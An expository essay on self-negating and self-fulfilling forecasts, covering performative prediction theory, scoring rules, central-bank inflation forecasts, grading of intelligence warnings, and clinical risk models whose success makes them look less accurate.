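Uneven responses can also reverse a good forecaster's ranking of dangers. Suppose she gives an 80% chance of attack in half her crises and 40% in the other half, and attacks would occur at those rates if the cabinet did nothing. The cabinet mobilises for the 80% crises, which stops six attacks in ten, and does nothing about the others. Attacks then follow 32% of her strong warnings and 40% of her weak ones. A reader of the record would conclude that she could not tell serious crises from mild ones, even though the cabinet used her forecasts to decide when to mobilise.

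### Forecasting the outcome with the reaction included

A forecaster can try to avoid this problem by predicting what will actually happen. If the cabinet is certain to mobilise whatever she says, this all-in forecast is 32%. Its expected score of 0.22 is the best available, and over many crises it will be well calibrated. But if the cabinet reacts to her number, it may decide that a 32% risk does not justify calling up reservists, and the chance of an attack then returns to 80%.

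Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who later helped to found game theory, argued in his 1928 thesis that valid economic forecasts were impossible, however good economic theory and statistics became. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount his reasoning in *Performative Prediction*: any economic forecast published with enough authority causes people to act, and their actions change the economy that the forecast described. Morgenstern thought the same difficulty affected predictions about society in general. Machine-learning researchers now call forecasts that influence their own outcomes "performative".

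The best-known reply is Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). They distinguished private predictions, which nobody acts on, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction of prices could still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about election forecasts, which may attract voters to the candidate who is ahead or to the one who is behind. All three concluded that a correct public forecast, meaning one that is still true after people have reacted to it, is possible in principle. If R(f) is the chance of the event once everyone has heard the forecast f, the forecaster needs a value of f for which R(f) = f, called a fixed point.

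Suppose that in a milder crisis the chance of an attack without any response is 40%, and that the cabinet's effort grows with its alarm, so that a 10% warning leads it to stop 10% of attacks and a 40% warning leads it to stop 40%. If the forecaster says 40%, the chance falls to 24%. If she says 24% instead, the cabinet does less and the chance is 30%. If she says 30%, it is 28%. If she keeps revising her forecast this way, it converges on 28.6%, where the cabinet does just enough to make the chance of an attack match her forecast.

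Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a drawing from Simon to prove that some forecast will match the outcome it produces. The drawing is a square, with the forecast running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the resulting outcome from 0 to 1 up the side. Forecast and outcome are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A line shows the outcome for every possible forecast. It starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If the line has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal at least once, and the forecast at any meeting point is correct.

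The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it, and there may be more than one. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that publishes the chance of a run on a bank, much like the bank in Merton's story. Publishing a figure changes the chance of a run, and the resulting chance matches the published figure at 10%, 60% and 90%. The newspaper would therefore be correct whether it printed 10% or 90%. The bank would probably survive in the first case and fail in the second, but accuracy gives the newspaper no reason to choose one over the other.

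The proof also assumes that a small change in the forecast never causes a jump in the outcome. This is reasonable for an election. The outcome is not strictly continuous, but millions of voters react at slightly different points, so it moves in tiny steps. The assumption is less reasonable for a cabinet, which either calls up the reserves or does not. Even markets with many participants can lack a correct forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work to a more general model of an economy under uncertainty. He found that, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even when the economy is otherwise well behaved.

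### When no forecast can be correct

Boeken and colleagues give a simple example in which every forecast is wrong. A forecaster states the chance that there will be many Covid-19 infections, and policymakers order social distancing if and only if that chance exceeds 50%. The example assumes that distancing always keeps infections low and that there are always many without it. If the forecaster says 50% or less, nobody orders distancing, there are many infections, and she should have said 100%. If she says more than 50%, policymakers order distancing, infections stay low, and she should have said 0%. Boeken and colleagues propose conditional forecasts, which give a separate probability for each policy but have difficulties of their own.

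This can happen even when the policy is only partly effective. In the 80% crisis, suppose the cabinet mobilises if and only if the forecast exceeds 50%. Any forecast up to 50% leaves the true chance at 80%, and any higher forecast lowers it to 32%, so no forecast is correct. Whether a correct forecast exists depends on the cabinet's threshold. If the threshold is 30%, a forecast of 32% is correct because it makes the cabinet mobilise, and if the threshold is 85%, a forecast of 80% is correct because the cabinet does nothing. No forecast is correct for thresholds from 32% up to just below 80%, and a reasonable cabinet might well choose one in that range.

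Uncertainty about the threshold can make a correct forecast possible again, in a sense. Suppose the forecaster thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 30% and 70%. From her point of view, the chance of mobilisation now rises with the number she reports, without a sudden jump. This gives a fixed point, a forecast that still matches her estimate after the cabinet has heard it, at about 53%. If she reports 53%, she estimates a 57% chance that the cabinet will mobilise, which brings her estimate of the chance of an attack to 53%. The forecast is an honest summary of what she believes, but it is never the chance the country actually faces, which is 32% if the cabinet mobilises and 80% if it does not.

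A forecaster could also introduce the uncertainty herself by sometimes choosing at random between forecasts. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that this can always achieve a form of calibration, even if the outcome jumps at a threshold. She does not need to know in advance how outcomes respond to her forecasts. She issues forecasts, sees what happens, and corrects herself using one of several known algorithms for making calibrated forecasts in sequence. For each new case, she then picks one of her past forecasting rules at random. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases, which is as fast as it does when forecasts have no effect on events. Nearly all earlier results of this kind assumed that outcomes respond smoothly, which excludes, for example, a school where counsellors give extra attention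 to every pupil whose predicted chance of success is below a fixed level.

Perdomo also shows how little this calibration may be worth. In the border crisis with a threshold of 50%, the forecaster could choose at random, saying 50% three times in eight and 50.1% five times in eight. The cabinet would stay put when she said 50%, and 80% of adversaries would attack, but it would mobilise when she said 50.1%, and only 32% would. Attacks would follow half her forecasts overall. A scorer who rounded forecasts to the nearest percentage point would find her perfectly calibrated, yet her Brier score would be 0.25, the same as if she had always said 50%. Separating the 50% forecasts from the 50.1% forecasts would show that neither group was calibrated. Perdomo's guarantee in cases like this one covers only tests that treat almost identical forecasts almost identically.

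In his own, starker example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who mixes forecasts of 50% with forecasts just above it is nearly perfectly calibrated but has an expected squared error of about 0.25, essentially the worst available. Always forecasting 0%, or always 100%, would reduce the error to 0.01, because the forecast itself would make the event almost impossible or almost certain. His theorem also needs many comparable cases with an unchanged reaction rule. A school with hundreds of pupils a year has those, but a cabinet facing its third border crisis in a decade, perhaps after an election, does not.

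### When the correct forecast does not earn the best score

Perdomo's example shows two ways to get a good score when forecasts affect outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call them learning (predicting well under present conditions) and steering (pushing events towards something easier to predict). The forecaster who said 69% to keep the army at home was steering.

Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault for a forecaster to steer outcomes. Perdomo argues that a forecaster who only matches outcomes misses an opportunity, since people usually predict illness or poverty in order to reduce it. But accuracy alone is a poor guide to which way to steer. In his example, forecasts of 0% and 100% score equally well, so if the event were a war, the score would give the forecaster no reason to prefer peace. He notes that a different measure of success could reward the better outcome directly.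 Oesterheld and colleagues want forecasters to report what they believe, and they treat any incentive to depart from a correct forecast as a defect of the scoring rule.

In the milder crisis, where the baseline danger is 40%, the forecaster can improve her expected score by exaggerating. The correct all-in forecast is 28.6%, with an expected Brier score of 0.204. If she says 33% instead, the cabinet works a little harder and the true chance falls to 27%. Her forecast is now more than six points too high, yet her expected score improves to 0.200. A 27% chance is further from an even bet than a 28.6% chance, so the outcome is easier to predict, and this outweighs the error in her forecast. Her exaggeration also makes the country slightly safer, but in other cases the forecast with the best expected score increases the danger, as it did for the forecaster who said 69%.

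Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any strictly proper scoring rule can reward an incorrect forecast when people react to it. A rule is strictly proper if honesty is the only way to get the best expected score when forecasts have no effect on events. For any such rule, they can construct a reaction for which exactly one forecast is correct, meaning accurate once people have reacted to it, but a different forecast scores better. This can happen even when a one-point change in the forecast always moves the outcome's probability by less than one point. They also show that if reactions vary smoothly and in a sufficiently random way, the correct forecast almost never has the best score. In their simulations with a score equivalent to the Brier score, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. When there are only two possible outcomes and the forecaster has limited influence, they can design rules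 that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a correct one as they like. This is impossible with three or more outcomes, such as a neighbour attacking in the north, attacking in the south or staying at home.

### Forecasting for an unpredictable policymaker

So far, the forecaster has gained from steering by making an event more or less likely. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2026), in *Forecasting with Feedback*, find a similar incentive in forecasts of quantities such as inflation, where it arises because the forecaster does not know how strongly the policymaker will react. In their main example, a central bank's staff forecast inflation, its committee sets interest rates after reading the forecast, and those rates then affect inflation.

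In their model the outcome is the sum of three parts:

outcome = state + action + noise.

The state is the inflation that the forecaster expects if the bank takes no action, which makes it the baseline forecast. Only the forecaster knows it. The noise is unpredictable and averages zero. The bank has a target, and under the simplest reaction rule in the paper it takes the forecast at face value and chooses

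action = x × (target − forecast).

The number x measures how strongly the bank reacts. If x is 1, the bank tries to close the whole gap between forecast and target, and if x is 0.5 it tries to close half. The forecaster knows the average of x, written μ, and its variance, written τ², but may not know its value on this occasion, for instance because committee members disagree with one another or the bank keeps its plans to itself.

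The forecaster wants the smallest expected squared error, which is the counterpart of the Brier score for quantities. Apart from the noise, which she cannot influence, the expected squared error has two components:

τ²(target − forecast)² + [state + μ(target − forecast) − forecast]².

The component on the left is the variance that the bank's unpredictable reaction adds to the outcome. It grows as the forecast moves away from the target, since x multiplies that gap. The component in square brackets is the bias, the average difference between outcome and forecast. The forecaster can always bring the bias to zero, but the forecast that does so may lie far from the target, where the variance is large. She does better to accept a little bias and say something closer to the target. The best forecast is

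[(τ² + μ(μ + 1)) × target + (μ + 1) × state] / [τ² + (μ + 1)²].

Suppose the target is 2%, the state is 6%, μ is 0.5 and τ² is 0.25. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is then (1 × 2 + 1.5 × 6) / 2.5 = 4.4%. The average outcome after that forecast is 6 + 0.5 × (2 − 4.4) = 4.8%, so the forecaster knowingly chooses a forecast that is 0.4 points too low on average. The unbiased forecast is 4.67%, which equals the average outcome that follows it, but its expected squared error is larger.

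For example, a bank that does nothing half the time and tries to close the whole gap the other half has the required average and variance. The table shows what follows each forecast, without the noise, which adds the same amount to every row.

| Forecast | Inflation if the bank does nothing | Inflation if it reacts fully | Average inflation | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.00% (the baseline forecast) | 6.00% | 2.00% | 4.00% | 8.00 |
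| 4.67% (unbiased) | 6.00% | 3.33% | 4.67% | 1.78 |
| 4.40% (best score) | 6.00% | 3.60% | 4.80% | 1.60 |

A lower forecast makes the bank's full reaction smaller, which brings the two possible outcomes closer together and makes the forecast more accurate. But it also leaves inflation further from the target. Inflation averages 4.8% after the best-scoring forecast and 4.0% after the baseline forecast, which has by far the worst score. Ranking the three forecasts by how close inflation came to the target exactly reverses their ranking by accuracy.

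The bias disappears if the forecaster can predict the bank's reaction exactly, because she can then correct for it in full. It also disappears if the bank sets its policy without looking at the forecast. Uncertainty about the policy still makes outcomes harder to predict in that case, but the forecast cannot affect that uncertainty. The bias therefore arises only when the policy responds to the forecast and the forecaster is unsure what the response will be, as is the case with most governments that receive warnings.

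The simple rule treats the bank as naive, because the bank reads the forecast as a baseline even though the forecaster has already allowed for its reaction. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu also analyse a bank that understands how the forecaster shades her numbers and infers the state from them. The figures in the table do not apply to that case. With μ at 0.5 and τ² at 0.25, their formula gives a forecast of 2% whatever the state is. The bank could not infer the state from that forecast, so the model has no such equilibrium at these values. If τ² is 0.09 instead, an equilibrium exists in which the forecaster says 3.6%, the bank infers that the state is 6%, and average inflation is 4.0%. The forecast is again 0.4 points too low, but the shading no longer misleads the bank. In this equilibrium, the forecast is always too low when the state is above the target and too high when it is below.

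### The Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts

Economists often test forecasts with a method that Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz published in 1969. They fit a straight line that predicts the outcome from the forecast. If the forecasts are good, the line should have a slope of one and pass through zero, so that a forecast one point higher goes with an outcome one point higher on average. Economists have usually read any other result as a sign that the forecasters were irrational or minded errors in one direction more than the other. The forecaster in the table would fail this test, with a slope of about 1.17, although she made the best use of everything she knew and minded errors in both directions equally.

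Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu apply the test to the inflation forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for the committee that sets American interest rates (published in the Greenbook, now the Tealbook). They used forecasts for four quarters ahead and, for each quarter from 1980 to 2019, ran the test on the previous forty quarters. The average error stayed on one side of zero for long periods before changing sign. The slope was close to one from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, dropped for a time, and returned to one by the end of the 1990s. It then fell sharply and was clearly negative by the mid-2000s, meaning that higher forecasts went with lower inflation. For roughly the last ten years of the period, it was indistinguishable from zero. Rossi and Sekhposyan tested the same forecasts in 2016 and described a breakdown of rationality around 2005.

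The feedback model offers an explanation more favorable to the staff. If the central bank on average closes the entire gap between expected inflation and its target, average inflation will equal the target whatever the staff forecast. The fitted line is then flat, and the forecasts appear to contain no information about inflation, even though the bank may have used them to keep it stable. The model is also consistent with the changes of sign, because the direction of its error depends on whether the economy is running above or below the target.

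Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu say that many other factors could have contributed to the errors, and that their aim is to point out a mechanism that earlier research had overlooked. Their caution is justified, because they did not estimate the bank's average reaction or its variance from data and so have not shown that either changed around 2000 in the way the explanation needs. The model can produce steep, flat or negative slopes depending on those two numbers, so almost any slope would have been compatible with it. Low and steady inflation in the 2010s would also tend to flatten the line, because there was little variation for any forecast to predict.

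It is also unclear whether the Greenbook numbers were baseline or all-in forecasts. Many economists treat them as conditional on an assumed path for interest rates, which would make them something like baseline forecasts. But the staff used some judgement to choose that path and then adjusted the results by hand. If they had the committee's likely reaction in mind when they did so, the published figures were partly all-in forecasts, and an outsider cannot tell how large that part was. The two kinds need different tests. If a forecast misses because the committee acted on it, a baseline forecast may still have been right, but an all-in forecast was wrong, though the forecaster may have accepted that error to get a better score.

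## How do intelligence services grade warnings?

Most intelligence services avoid these scoring problems by grading process rather than accuracy. They assess how analysts reach and present their judgments, and don't compare the judgments with what happened later. British and American officials both tried grading by accuracy in the 1950s, and the Americans gave it up.

### Early attempts to count hits

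Kevin Riehle, who spent his career in US intelligence, writes in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (2025) that Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee commissioned a review in 1951 of its assessments of communist intentions since 1947. The reviewers marked 25 of the 36 assessments "proved correct", eight "not yet proved incorrect" and three incorrect. They also noted that the committee had missed the Berlin blockade and the North Korean attack on South Korea, and had worded some judgments so loosely that it left itself a wide margin of error.

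In 1955 the American office that wrote National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' joint assessments for senior officials, began "validity studies" of them. Reviewers usually waited six to twelve months and then marked each main judgment "on target", "off the mark" or "cannot tell". Abbot Smith, who later ran the office, wrote in 1969 that he had tried to calculate how often its judgments were right and found it impossible. Kristan Wheaton's *Evaluating Intelligence* (2009) describes the analysts' immense relief when the CIA let the effort lapse.

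The American grading system had no category for a warning that prevented the event it predicted. In the invented border crisis, the warning belongs under "cannot tell" if a quiet fortnight follows the mobilisation. But a reviewer who saw a clear warning of an attack and knew that none came could easily have marked it "off the mark".

Stephen Marrin's 2012 article made this part of a wider case against judging intelligence services by their accuracy. He argued that every service fails if the standard is perfection, because nobody foresees everything. Scholars have therefore borrowed the batting average from baseball, and the political scientist Robert Jervis suggested that being right one time in three would be quite good. Marrin replied that nobody can determine what a service's average is or what it ought to be. Self-negating prophecies are one reason, and loose wording is another. He asked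 whether the CIA would have been right or wrong if it had said that Iraq "probably" had weapons of mass destruction.

Marrin thought that asking officials whether they found the analysis useful was an unsatisfactory substitute. Officials may like a report because it supports what they have already decided. He concluded that scholars cannot agree on how to grade analysis because they do not agree on what it is for.

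### Directive 203

In 2004, after the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken judgments about Iraqi weapons, Congress passed a law that changed how American intelligence agencies produce analysis and created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to oversee them. ODNI issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007. The current version, *Analytic Standards*, dates from 2015 and governs both how analysts write reports and how evaluators judge them.

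The directive requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine standards for the craft of analysis, or "tradecraft". Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumption, and consider alternatives. They must also show why their analysis is relevant to the reader, argue logically, explain any change from earlier judgments, make accurate judgments, and use graphics where helpful.

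Riehle describes how an ODNI office grades a random sample of reports each year. Two evaluators separately mark each report from 0 to 3 on every standard they assess, then agree on a joint mark, which a third evaluator reviews. They leave out the eighth standard, accuracy, because it is hard to determine. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs a similar scheme, in which two analysts from outside the division that wrote a report grade it. The agency publishes results only in aggregate so that the grades do not count against individuals.

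This kind of grading has an advantage for self-negating warnings. The parliamentary committee in the invented case could ask whether the service described its sources fairly, gave a probability and considered that the neighbour might only be holding an exercise, without knowing whether the mobilisation deterred an attack. But a service that habitually exaggerated could also earn good marks for clear, well-argued reports, especially from evaluators who did not know the subject.

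The office has sometimes measured accuracy on request. Riehle cites a declassified 2016 review in which 87% of the agencies' judgments about the future "tested accurate", compared with about 56% for the Office of Naval Intelligence. The reviewers also classed 45% of all the judgments as unclear. These figures do not show how many of the inaccurate judgments were warnings that somebody acted on.

### Does good process predict accuracy?

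Grading by process can substitute for grading by accuracy only if better process leads to more accurate judgments. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), called this assumption a "massive institutional bet" that nobody had tested. They pointed out that the agencies had the data to check whether the analysts whom managers rated best at following the guidelines also made the most accurate forecasts.

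In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) wrote that the common sense of prominent insiders had replaced systematic testing. They also hypothesized that some current practices might make analysis worse.

Researchers have made more progress on whether evaluators apply the standards consistently. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, identify three assumptions behind the directive: that evaluators can use the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. In two experiments, they found practical limits on the first. For a larger test, described in *Better Together*, Marcoci and colleagues (2019) had 15 people use a scheme based on the directive to grade 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. Individual grades were unreliable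 even after training, but averages across several graders had good to excellent reliability. They recommended at least three graders per report, because real problems would be harder than their invented ones.

Even if grades are consistent, they may not measure what they should. The philosopher Tim van Gelder has raised this question about the method, and in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (2019) he also questions how to calculate an overall score. Riehle quotes his worry that a tired evaluator may tick boxes for superficial signs of quality. In 2010 a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency reported that its products were steadily improving against the standards, but this shows only that analysts were following the standards more closely.

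Officials' responses to warnings would complicate the test that Tetlock and Mellers proposed. The standards reward clear, relevant and well-argued reports, which are also more likely to persuade officials to act. If officials then prevent the events, the analysts who best follow the standards could get the worst accuracy scores. A fair test would need forecasts of events that policy could hardly affect, such as a distant election or a rival's missile test, and the result might not hold for warnings.

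### Counting over many estimates

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) give the fullest reply to the sceptics in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*. They argue that the agencies could score their estimates without changing how they write them, and they answer five objections.

Some critics object that a probability is never simply right or wrong. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that luck evens out over many estimates, just as a poor poker player wins some hands but loses over time. Others object that every intelligence question is unique. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that the purpose is to measure analysts' judgment, which is needed because past frequencies cannot settle unique questions.

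A third objection is that there is no rigorous way to keep score. They agree that the batting average is a bad measure because it treats "likely" and "almost certain" alike, but the Brier and logarithmic scores distinguish between the two. They accept that questions differ in difficulty and recommend comparing only analysts who work on similar questions.

Many analysts also dislike putting numbers on their judgments. Friedman and Zeckhauser say analysts can keep using words in published reports, as long as scorers agree on a number for each word. "Likely" would be about 65% if the agencies' seven standard terms were evenly spaced, and a review of 20 studies found that people take it to mean about 69%. Scorers could also just check whether events rated "very likely" happen more often than those rated "likely".

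The last objection is that scoring takes too much work. Smith estimated that scoring nearly twenty years of intelligence estimates would mean reading at least 25,000 judgments. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that four people could keep up by assessing one judgment a day each. With weekends off it would take five people, which is still a small staff.

None of the five answers deals with consumers who change the outcome. Under their scheme, an analyst records an event and its probability, and on the due date somebody enters 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A heeded warning of an attack that never came therefore gets a 0. Evaluators who cannot tell whether something happened can enter a fraction such as 0.5, but in the border crisis everyone knows that there was no attack. The scorer would have to enter the chance that an attack would have come without the mobilisation, which is what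 the committee is arguing about.

Their other arguments also weaken once officials respond to warnings. Collecting more estimates does not remove the effect of those responses on outcomes, and comparing teams on similar questions is unfair if officials listen to one team more than the other.

The scheme avoids this problem for judgments about the present and past, which Friedman and Zeckhauser count as estimates. One example is the 2007 judgment that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme. No later policy could change whether Iran had halted it by then, although the evidence might never come out. Warnings contain judgments like this too. If a service says that the neighbour has already moved bridging equipment to the border, a mobilisation cannot make that statement false.

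### Can scorers measure the feedback?

*Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010), the MITRE study that collected analysts' objections, calls the idea that warnings can negate themselves an interesting hypothesis but a poor reason not to collect data. It reports "no hint" of the effect in its own data.

Lehner and colleagues took 144 forecast events from ten published reports. Readers inferred a probability from the wording of each forecast, and experts who had not seen the forecasts judged whether the events had happened. The forecasts were fairly well calibrated. Of 34 events that readers put at 80%, 28 happened. Lehner and colleagues argue that if the forecasts had changed many events, the good calibration would be a misleading coincidence.

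The sample was poorly suited to detecting policy feedback. Eight of the ten reports came from the commercial publishers Jane's and STRATFOR, whose forecasts for countries such as Sudan and South Africa were unlikely to prompt military action. The other two were declassified summaries of National Intelligence Estimates on Iraq and terrorism. At six of the seven probability levels with enough cases to plot, events happened less often than forecast. Prevention would produce that pattern, but so would ordinary overconfidence, which Lehner and colleagues reasonably take to be the explanation.

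One proposal is to sort forecasts by whether they clearly affected events, may have affected them or clearly did not, and then compare accuracy across the groups. This would at least show whether heeded warnings are less accurate, though not why, since the heeded cases may have been more dangerous to begin with. Whoever sorts the forecasts would also have to judge whether each warning changed events, which is the original problem. Recording whether officials acted would be easier.

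Intelligence services often don't know whether an analysis influenced a decision. Riehle treats influence as one way to grade analysis, alongside process and accuracy, and finds it the hardest to establish. Within days of one of his own reports, an operation took place that was closely in line with it, but he never learned whether the two were connected. Few readers return feedback forms, and those who do tend to be very pleased or very annoyed. From 1955 the CIA listed the estimates that had fed into national security policy, while the same office was running its validity studies. Combining the list with the studies would have given reviewers a rough version of the groups that Lehner and colleagues wanted, but Riehle describes no attempt to do so.

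A warning's accuracy is easiest to check when the warning had no influence. In October 1990 a National Intelligence Estimate predicted that Yugoslavia's federal system would collapse within a year and the country would break up amid ethnic violence. Riehle calls the estimate remarkably accurate, but it had little effect on American policy. Officials were busy with the Soviet Union and German reunification, two of the most senior considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia, and according to the estimate there was little the United States could do. If it had persuaded Washington to intervene, it might have been much harder to grade.

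### Canada's forecasts

The best-known scoring of a working intelligence unit's forecasts comes from Canada. Alan Barnes was already tracking whether his unit's forecasts came true when he met David Mandel, a government research psychologist. Mandel writes in Policy Options that intelligence organisations hardly ever do this, partly because it takes so long. Their joint study, published in 2014, covered the Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat.

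Mandel and Barnes converted each statement of likelihood into one of nine numbers, and two experts from outside the secretariat judged what had happened. By Riehle's account, 5% of the time the analysts missed events that happened, and 7% of the time they forecast events that did not happen. Friedman and Zeckhauser say the researchers could use 1,943 of the 2,897 forecasts, or 67%, while Riehle says that 80% were clear enough to judge.

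The outside experts judged whether an event happened, so if a government prevented a forecast event, the forecast would have counted as a false alarm. Given the 7% figure, only a small share of the forecasts can have been misgraded this way, even if prevention explained every false alarm. But those forecasts could include the most serious warnings, which governments are most likely to act on.

Mandel and Barnes separated forecasts by their importance for policy. The analysts were generally underconfident, meaning that events they called likely happened more often than they said and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident about the forecasts that mattered most to policy. Effective prevention should make strong warnings look overconfident, so this is some evidence against a large effect of prevention on the scores. It is not conclusive, because prevention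 also makes weak warnings look underconfident, and a forecast can matter to Canadian policy even if Canada has no power over the event.

That lack of power is probably why Canada's forecasts are easier to score. If an analyst in Ottawa predicts a coup in an African capital, the government may move its embassy staff or revise its travel advice, but neither is likely to stop the coup. An American analyst's government might respond to the same forecast by phoning the generals. The Canadian can also include the American reaction in her all-in forecast without changing that reaction, since Washington does not rely on Ottawa's forecasts to decide what to do.

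A middle power's warnings can sometimes change events too, because it shares intelligence with its allies and can act on threats to its own borders or troops abroad. Nobody can yet measure the difference by comparing Ottawa's record with Washington's. In 2014 Friedman and Zeckhauser could find no systematic record of the accuracy of American estimates. A good score in Ottawa is therefore weak evidence that warnings given to a government with more power to respond are accurate.

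### Too many alerts, then too few

Tetlock and Mellers use the term "accountability ping-pong" for what happens when nobody keeps a trusted score of a service's warnings. Critics attack the service for missing an event, so it lowers its threshold for raising an alert. It then gets a reputation for false alarms and raises the threshold again, which makes another miss more likely. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas better analysis would reduce both.

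They mention self-negating prophecies in passing, noting that the September 2001 attacks would not have happened if an agency had possessed usable information about them. They do not work out how this affects their two error rates, but a simple example shows that heeded warnings make both look worse. Suppose that an adversary intends to attack in 50 of 100 crises. A service raises an alert in 40 of those 50 and in 10 of the other 50. Every alert leads to a mobilisation, and mobilising stops six in ten of the planned attacks.

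| What happened | Crises if nobody acts on alerts | Crises if the government mobilises after every alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, then attack | 40 | 16 |
| Alert, no attack | 10 | 34 |
| No alert, then attack | 10 | 10 |
| No alert, no attack | 40 | 40 |

If nobody acts on its warnings, the service warns of 80% of attacks and raises an alert in 20% of quiet crises. If the government mobilises in response, the service is just as skilled, but it appears to have warned of only 16 of 26 attacks (62%) and to have raised an alert in 34 of 74 quiet crises (46%). Critics of the second record could argue equally well for more alerts or for fewer. The service's most obvious failures would be the ten attacks it missed, because its warnings had prevented many of the others.

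Tetlock and Mellers want the agencies to escape the cycle by publishing transparent accuracy scores. This would probably help with forecasts of events that officials cannot affect, but scoring warnings without accounting for the government's response would mislead in the same way as the table.

### What analysts learn to do

Riehle reports that when General Martin Herem took command of Estonia's defence forces in 2018, he told his intelligence chief that "failure is written into your job description". If intelligence warned of war, the forces would mobilise. If no war then came, people would blame intelligence for a false alarm, even if the mobilisation had deterred the enemy. They would also blame it if war came without a warning.

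One response is to be vague. Tetlock and Mellers argue that a service facing blame for unpredictable events will sensibly qualify its estimates as much as it can get away with. Under the accuracy standard in ODNI's directive, analysts are told not to avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong, but evaluators leave that standard out. In a chapter for the National Academies, Tetlock and Mellers point out that the form of accountability can change what analysts say they think, or how they actually think.

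Warning analysts also have a reason to exaggerate, because frightening numbers get attention. Friedman and Zeckhauser observe that officials respond by discounting warnings without knowing how much to discount, and suggest that measuring accuracy would curb the exaggeration. It would, but it would also penalise honest analysts whose strong warnings people act on, so analysts who cared mainly about their scores would have a reason to avoid giving strong warnings.

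When an event that an analyst warned about does not happen, the analyst can say that the warning prevented it. Sometimes this is true and can be checked. A service that warns of a bomb plot and then helps the police arrest the plotters may have explosives, messages and a trial as evidence. Deterrence seldom leaves such evidence, as the argument over Israel's alert of May 1973 showed, so critics usually cannot prove or refute the analyst's claim.

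Tetlock and Mellers discuss a similar evasion among foreign policy experts, who can always blame a failed prediction on poor implementation or unrelated forces. They propose that each side state in advance what evidence would change its mind and by how much. For a warning service, that would mean stating both the danger and how much the response should reduce it. Suppose the service says before each mobilisation that the chance of an attack is 80% without it and that mobilising stops nine attacks in ten. It should then expect an attack after about 8% of its heeded warnings. If both figures were right, the chance of fifty such warnings passing without an attack would be under 2%, so after such a record the service could no longer defend both figures.

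If a service claims that its response always works, no number of quiet fortnights can disprove it, and few countries face fifty comparable crises against which to test an estimate. The service would also have to state how likely the mobilisation is to fail before anybody knows the outcome, when officials may not welcome it. Afterwards, officials have their own account of events to protect. Thomas Fingar, who once oversaw analysis across the American intelligence agencies, said that Washington recognises only two possibilities, "policy success and intelligence failure". Ministers can take credit for ordering the mobilisation if they conclude that it deterred an attack, or blame the warning if they conclude that no attack was coming.

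## How do medicine, epidemic forecasting and famine warning handle the same problem?

Doctors, epidemic modellers and famine analysts see far more comparable cases than a cabinet does. With that many cases and a record of who received which treatment, researchers can sometimes measure how much the response changed the outcome.

### Why a useful risk model seems to get worse

Many hospitals use risk models, computer programs that estimate a patient's chance of, for example, a heart attack from age, blood pressure and other data. Suppose a clinic's model gives 100 patients a 40% chance of a heart attack and another 100 a 10% chance, and both figures are right for people who take no medicine. Without treatment, 40 high-risk patients and 10 low-risk patients would have a heart attack. The clinic gives the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk, and only 20 of them have one. The model has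 helped to prevent 20 heart attacks, but anyone who checks its predictions will find that the rate it predicted for the high-risk group was twice the actual rate.

The model will also seem worse at telling patients apart. Medical researchers call this ability "discrimination" and usually measure it with the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who goes on to have a heart attack than to one who does not, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In this clinic the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 once the high-risk patients start taking the drug. *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) points out that the better a model and its treatment work, the faster the model will appear to decay.

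The usual response when a model's performance declines is to retrain it on recent data, which can undo the benefit. The clinic's new data show a 20% risk in the high-risk group, so the retrained model predicts 20%. If doctors prescribe the drug only above 25%, they will stop prescribing it, and the risk will return to 40%.

In the 1990s researchers trained several models on the records of pneumonia patients, and one model predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals had been sending asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care had lowered their death rate. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, recalled in 2015 that the team worried about what would happen if a hospital used such a model to decide which patients could safely go home.

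### A model can stay accurate while harming patients

A model may do harm without losing accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, because the side effects are hard on them. The hospital builds a model to predict who will survive six months and reserves treatment for those with the best prospects. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so they continue to receive radiotherapy, while patients with fast-growing tumours do not. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital is treating the wrong patients.

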